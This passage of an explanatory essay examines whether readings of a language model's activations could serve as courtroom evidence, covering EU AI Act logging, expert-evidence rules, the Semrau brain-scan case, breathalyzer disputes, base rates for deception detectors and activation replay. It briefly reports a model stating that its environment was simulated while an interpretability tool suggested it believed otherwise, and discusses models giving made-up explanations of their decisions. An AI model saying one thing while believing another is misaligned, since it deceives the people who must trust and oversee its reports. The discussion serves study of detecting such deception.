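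These logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and that chapter's start date was 2 August 2026. But the article covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can use it before December 2027.

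### Justification or mechanism?

Górski thinks technical explanations are wrong for someone who has been refused a loan. A bank might tell an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that it would have approved the loan if they had been 50. The first explanation is hard to interpret, and the applicant can't act on either. The methods that produce these explanations also only approximate the model. When researchers showed lawyers such explanations, the lawyers found them unlike anything they normally worked with.

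Górski compares the bank with a judge. The parties to a case expect a judgment to set out the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, which they can attack on appeal. Nobody expects it to describe which of the judge's neurons fired or how the judge's mind wandered. He likewise wants the bank to explain which data it used, why the data were relevant and how they led to the refusal under the law and the bank's own rules.

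A case about teachers in Houston supports him. The school district used a secret algorithm to score teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017, a federal court let the teachers pursue a claim that this violated their right to due process, because they could not check whether their scores were correct. They needed the data and the calculation, and an account of the concepts the algorithm had learned would not have helped them. For AI agents, a record of what the agent received, who approved its plan and what it did will often be enough to establish who was responsible.

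A justification can be sound without being the real reason for a decision. A bank could truthfully say that an applicant's income was irregular when its model had in fact rejected her because of her neighbourhood. Courts sometimes reject a stated reason because it was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. Ordinary records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before anyone offered that reason.

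US agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, hopes that interpretability could provide evidence of how a model reached an automated government decision. He argues that courts have long relied on written reasons and procedures because they had no way to check an official's actual thinking, but written reasons show only what officials say they did. A court might be able to learn whether a model really considered an objection from the public, or whether its activations contained a pattern associated with pretext.

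Caputo calls this possibility speculative, and his main proposals do not depend on it. Agencies would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each system, and courts would defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. Because a language model's explanation of its own decision can be made up, he proposes checking each explanation against the evidence on file and testing whether the factors it mentions affect decisions in similar cases.

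Górski and Caputo disagree about what to conclude from the way courts treat people. Górski argues that mechanisms are the wrong kind of explanation, since nobody asks for a judge's brain activity. Caputo argues that courts settled for stated reasons because they could get nothing better. Both can be right about different users of an explanation. An applicant who wants to correct an error or apply again needs a justification, while a regulator who suspects that the justification is false needs evidence of what caused the decision. Górski accepts that developers and auditors need different explanations from consumers.

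*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) also defends stated reasons, but on the ground that accountability has always meant judging the explanation someone offers. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on text that rejected norms of fairness, and the models began to justify their choices by self-interest. A model's stated reasons can therefore reveal something about its training even if they don't describe how it reached a decision. But the researchers could also suppress or bring out this pattern with a system prompt, an instruction from whoever deploys the model, so a company that deploys a model has some control over the reasons it states.

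### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a language model to read loan applications and bank statements. It refuses Maria a loan of €10,000 and gives irregular income as the reason. Her statements show payments to a maternity clinic, and she suspects that the system turned her down because she is pregnant. EU law on equal access to goods and services treats that as sex discrimination. Her dispute raises several questions:

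| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the bank use, and which documents did it read? | Logs |
| Did an employee review the refusal? | Logs of approvals |
| Were the figures for her income correct? | Her payslips and the bank's data |
| Would a steadier income have changed the result? | Running the model again with different figures |
| Did the clinic payments make a refusal more likely? | Running the model again with different payments |
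| Did the model infer her pregnancy from the pattern of her income and hold it against her? | Internal evidence |

Maria may be able to win with only the answers to the first three questions. If the system counted one month's salary as zero because of a scanning error, she can have the mistake corrected without knowing anything about the model.

The clinic payments require more care, because they are also expenses, which a lender may consider. An expert could run the application 200 times as it stands, 200 times with the payments going to a furniture shop and 200 times without them. With invented results:

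| Version of the application | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 140 (70%) |
| Same amounts paid to a furniture shop | 80 (40%) |
| No such payments | 76 (38%) |

The amount paid has little effect on the refusal rate, but a payment to a maternity clinic raises the rate by 30 percentage points. This is strong evidence of a problem with the system, and the expert did not have to look inside the model to find it.

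It is weaker evidence about Maria's own refusal, because the system would often have refused her anyway. In every 100 runs, the original application leads to 70 refusals and the furniture version to 40. At least 30 of the 70 refusals must therefore depend on the clinic. At most 60 can, because the furniture version leads to only 60 approvals. The chance that her refusal depended on the clinic is between

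30/70 ≈ 43% and 60/70 ≈ 86%

If a court required her to show that this was more likely than not, it could not decide from these figures alone. Under EU equality law, she only has to prove facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the bank then has to prove that there was none. The test results would probably be enough to establish that presumption, and internal evidence would then be more useful to the bank than to her.

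The last question in the first table is harder to answer with reruns. Suppose Maria's income also dropped for several months because she worked fewer hours during her pregnancy. The bank may consider lower income, but the model might infer the pregnancy from the timing of the drop. Removing that clue from the application would also change the financial facts.

An expert with access to the model could rerun the same applications while suppressing the direction for pregnancy in the model's activations. If refusals fell sharply, and suppressing random directions had no such effect, the model's inference that an applicant was pregnant probably contributed to the refusals. That conclusion would still depend on whether the direction really represents pregnancy and on what else suppressing it changes.

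The GDPR restricts the processing of health data, so an inference about a person's health could matter even if it had no effect on the decision. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that similar protection covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. It is unclear whether activating a pregnancy feature for a fraction of a second counts as processing health data. If it does, a reading of that feature could be relevant to a claim against the bank even when suppressing the feature doesn't change the decision.

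## What would a reading of a model's activations need to count as evidence?

An expert who testified that a bank's model had inferred a customer's pregnancy would have to show that the method behind the claim works. No court is known to have admitted a reading of a language model's activations as evidence, so the best guides are the general rules on expert testimony and the disputes over two older technologies, brain-scan lie detection and the breathalyzer.

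In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. JD Supra's *The Amended FRE 702* describes the version in force since December 2023, under which the side offering an expert must show that each of these is more likely true than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
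4. The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends only on general acceptance.

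Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. This is a particular problem for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A juror who reads that a model was "building a justification for continuing" may take it for a confession, even though a second model wrote those words and such models often invent details.

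### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on an AI tool. It is less clear what happens when a witness with no expertise, such as a bank employee who runs an NLA and prints the explanation, presents the tool's output. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to that evidence.

The proposal has stalled. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee revised the proposal in May 2026 but decided to consult technology experts before going further. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it agreed in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as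 "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule is needed. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association considers it redundant because existing rules already cover complex computer analysis. In U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), a witness reports finding no case in which anyone tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence without expert testimony was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts may be right, because the witness's claim covers only generative AI, and facial recognition, one of the committee's examples, is not generative.

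The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead, according to the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would extend this rule to what an AI told them, with exceptions for reliable statements. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

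The committee's draft has no legal force, but it is the most specific guide to what judges might ask about an activation reading. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain that, the court should usually exclude the evidence unless validation studies show a low error rate. An NLA is a language model, so its output would probably need such studies. A linear probe is easier to explain because it only adds up weighted numbers, but explaining the calculation doesn't establish that the total measures deception.

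### The brain-scan case

Lorne Semrau ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing for more expensive services than his doctors had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith. To support this, his lawyer arranged for him to answer questions in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Steven Laken, whose company sold the test, was prepared to testify that Semrau had been generally truthful.

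The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Judge Stranch, 2012), the first ruling in the country on whether such a test is admissible in a criminal case. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, but conceded that one study had produced 71%. He also said the method judged truthful people to be lying about 60% to 70% of the time.

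Many of the problems have close equivalents in interpretability:

| Problem with the brain scan | Equivalent for an activation reading |
|---|---|
| Volunteers had "stolen" a ring or a watch for a study and faced no real accusation | Researchers test a tool on a model they have trained to hide a motive |
| The studies covered people aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63 | An expert uses a probe on a model or a kind of text that its tests did not cover |
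| The result applied to all the answers together, so Semrau could have lied in some of them | A signal averaged over a long response doesn't show which statement was false |
| The scan measured what he believed in the scanner, years after the billing | Questions put to a model after an incident show its state at that later time |
| The prosecution didn't know about the test and couldn't propose questions | A company examines its own model in private and discloses the result it likes |

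The trial-level judge concluded that the real-life error rate of fMRI lie detection was "unknown", according to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that, a month before the appeals ruling, a Maryland judge applying the *Frye* test excluded a brain scan from a murder trial because he found that scientists did not generally accept the technique for detecting lies.

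An activation reading has two advantages over a brain scan. An expert can often recompute the activations the model had during the incident, whereas nobody can scan a brain as it was in the past. The expert can also change the activations along one direction, rerun the model and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Testing, standards and acceptance

The second advantage makes some claims easy to test. If suppressing a pregnancy direction affects a bank's refusals no more than suppressing random directions does, the claim that the pregnancy direction contributed to them fails. There is no equally direct test of whether the model *knew* the customer was pregnant. Expert testimony would therefore be easier to defend if it described effects and avoided words such as "knew" and "intended".

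A method for reading activations should also find no learned features in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders produce features that look interpretable even in untrained transformers with random weights. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

Peer review helps less than a judge might expect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but their methods made them impossible to compare. The paper also cites work suggesting that several explanations can fit a model's behaviour equally well.

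There are no agreed standards for which layer to examine, which tokens to include or how strong a signal must be. Whether a reading is accepted as evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. Researchers widely accept that probes can predict some properties of a text and that interventions can reveal causes, but Sharkey and colleagues list validating descriptions of a model's components among the field's open problems. A judge could therefore reasonably admit the results of an intervention but exclude an NLA's account of the model's motives.

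### What a positive reading proves

*More on Semrau* (2012) points out that describing a test's errors takes two numbers. For a deception detector, these are the share of deceptive answers it flags and the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. Suppose they are 80% and 20%. If p is the probability of deception before the reading, the probability after a positive reading is

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

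Suppose a detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 20% of honest ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, it flags 400 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones, so a flagged answer has an 80% chance of being deceptive. If only 50 are deceptive, it flags 40 of those and 190 honest ones, so the chance is 40/230, or about 17%. An expert could correctly call the detector "80% accurate" in both cases, but a jury could easily take this to mean that a flagged answer was 80% likely to be deceptive.

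Reducing false alarms makes a large difference:

| Probability before the reading | After a positive reading, 20% false alarms | After a positive reading, 1% false alarms | After a negative reading, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 95% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% | 81% | 1% |

The expert can avoid choosing a starting probability by reporting how much the reading changes the odds. Here a positive reading is four times as common for deceptive answers as for honest ones (80/20), so it multiplies the odds of deception by four. The judge or jury can combine this factor with the other evidence. The starting probability depends on how the case arose. It is low if someone ran the detector on a million conversations and sued over the ones it flagged, and higher if emails or logs had already raised suspicion.

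For most readings, nobody has measured both how often the signal appears when what it indicates is true and how often it appears when that is false. When Claude Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, Anthropic's NLA gave a "this is real" signal for 19% of the actions examined. If the same signal appeared in 2% of cases in which a model sincerely and correctly called its environment simulated, it would multiply the odds of a mismatch between what the model said and what it believed by more than nine, but if it appeared in 19% of those cases, it would leave the odds unchanged.

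Showing that false alarms are rare requires testing the detector on many honest answers. A detector that flags none of 100 could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At that rate and a starting probability of 5%, a positive reading would mean only a 58% chance of deception. The honest answers must also resemble those in the case, or the court will have the same problem it had with Semrau's age. JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify* quotes the official note to the 2023 amendment, which warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective. Laken's report had called a result like Semrau's final one "100% accurate" for a truthful person.

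### Breathalyzers and access to the machine

Drivers accused of drunk driving have spent years trying to inspect breathalyzers, whose software belongs to private companies. In *State v. Chun* (2008), outside firms reviewed the source code of the Alcotest, a breathalyzer, for the manufacturer and for the defendants. The defendants' reviewers found an error that could produce a wrong result when a driver gave a third breath sample. The New Jersey Supreme Court still found the device reliable enough, but required a correction and set conditions on using its results.

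In 2009, Minnesota's highest court considered what defendants must show to get the code of a device that had measured their alcohol levels. It ruled for a defendant who had submitted expert material explaining how defects in the code could affect his result, and against another who had submitted nothing of the kind. After experts had examined the code, the court held in 2012 that its flaws did not make the device's alcohol readings unreliable.

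The most damaging discovery about breath tests was that the state laboratory in Massachusetts had withheld records of failed calibrations, which had little to do with code. In 2023 the state's highest court excluded nearly eight years of breath tests from prosecutions. An activation reading would need comparable records, showing for example how often the probe had failed its tests and whether anyone had changed its threshold.

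A laboratory can check a breathalyzer with gas containing a known amount of alcohol, but there is no equivalent sample of deception for calibrating a probe. A breathalyzer's rules can also be read in its source code, whereas a language model's weights don't contain its rules in readable form, so a claimant who obtained the weights would still need an expert, powerful computers and suitable tools.

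The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party inspect, test and sample relevant electronic information if the burden is proportionate to the case. A court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers it provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the experts' work.

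A similar arrangement for activations would keep the weights secret, but the company might work out the other side's strategy from the features it examined. The court could avoid this by appointing a neutral expert. If a bank uses another company's model over the internet, the bank doesn't hold the weights, so the bank's customer would have to seek access from the developer. Furman reports that the draft note to Rule 707 would have judges consider whether opponents and independent evaluators have real access to the system, for example through research licences.

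### Saving activations or recomputing them

Inspecting a model is of limited use if nobody can recover its state during the incident. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, produces this much data for each token at two bytes a number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes

That counts one activation per layer and leaves out the neurons and attention patterns within it. For an agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens, the options are roughly:

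| Record | Size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 0.4 MB | All activations |
| 300 active SAE features per token at one layer | 180 MB | Other layers and anything the SAE misses |
| Activations at one layer | 1.6 GB | Other layers |
| Activations at all 80 layers | 131 GB | Activity within each layer |

Saving every activation is possible for a few high-risk tasks but impractical for a service with millions of users. The alternative is replay, in which the company saves the weights and the exact tokens and recomputes the activations if there is a dispute. This model's weights take up about 140 GB, but the company needs to save them only once per version. To generate the same text again, it would also need the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. It can recompute the activations without the seed because the saved tokens already contain the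 results of those choices.

Even with all of this, replay can be inexact, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 go up in steps of two:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

In the first line, each 1 disappears in the rounding. Models usually add numbers more precisely than this, so the differences are much smaller, but they can grow from layer to layer. The order of addition can change with the processor, the software, and how many other users' requests the system handles at the same time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on the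 number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Other causes can produce larger errors. The company may have served a compressed version of the model, or added a hidden instruction that nobody recorded. Saving the text without the tokens can also cause errors, because the same text can sometimes be divided into tokens in more than one way. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

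Small rounding differences should not change the result for a strong signal, but they may for one close to a detector's threshold. An expert could replay the record on several kinds of hardware and report the range of results. It would also help if the company had logged the probability the model gave to each token it wrote, which takes only a few bytes per token. If the replayed probabilities differ greatly from the logged ones, something in the replay is wrong. These checks don't help if someone has falsified both the transcript and the log.

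US law does not generally require a company to create records it would not otherwise make. But once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep the relevant electronic information it already has. Deleting the only copy of an old model after that point could lead to penalties.

### Choosing the favourable reading

A 1,000-token answer from an 80-layer model has 80,000 activations, and an expert can examine each one with several tools. If a tool has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each reading, and an expert takes 20 independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is

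1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Readings from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. But a party that reports only the positive reading makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. A company could just as easily keep trying tools until one showed nothing suspicious.

Semrau's scans show how this can happen without obvious dishonesty. The first scan, about his billing codes, gave the result "not deceptive". The second, about another kind of charge, gave "being deceptive". Laken blamed fatigue, shortened the questions and scanned him again, and the result was "not deceptive". Fatigue may have been the correct explanation, but nobody had planned to repeat the first scan, whose result was in Semrau's favor.

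The choice of measure can also decide the result. Researchers often look for causes with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Suppose a model can refuse a loan, approve it or ask for more documents, and gives all three a score of 2. An expert patches two components, with these invented results:

| Patch | Scores: refuse, approve, ask | Refuse score minus approve score | Probability of refusal |
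|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Component A | 3, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 58% |
| Component B | 2.8, 2, 0 | 0.8 | 66% |

Component A has a larger effect than component B on the difference in scores, but B has a larger effect on the probability. If A responds to income and B responds to pregnancy, the bank's expert and the customer's expert could each truthfully name a different main cause. To prevent this, the parties could agree on the model version, layers, tokens, measure and comparison tests before anyone sees a result, and then disclose every reading.

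Lan and colleagues want the field to develop guidelines that would make such choices easier to check. Their early examples include testing random cases instead of hand-picked ones, reporting failures, running the method on a model with scrambled weights, and intervening on the model to confirm correlations. For SAE features, they recommend checking how often the feature fails to activate when its concept is present. They also propose a public platform where researchers would post failed replications and small corrections that rarely become papers, and debate which practices should become standard.

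They acknowledge that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should rely on the guidelines until researchers have tested and refined them. The platform would also need many active users, which it does not yet have, and researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work.

Another part of the proposal would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and warn people following the claim if any of those experiments or assumptions turned out to be wrong. The bank's lawyers could then look up the tests behind the "pregnancy" label and see whether anyone had since failed to reproduce them.
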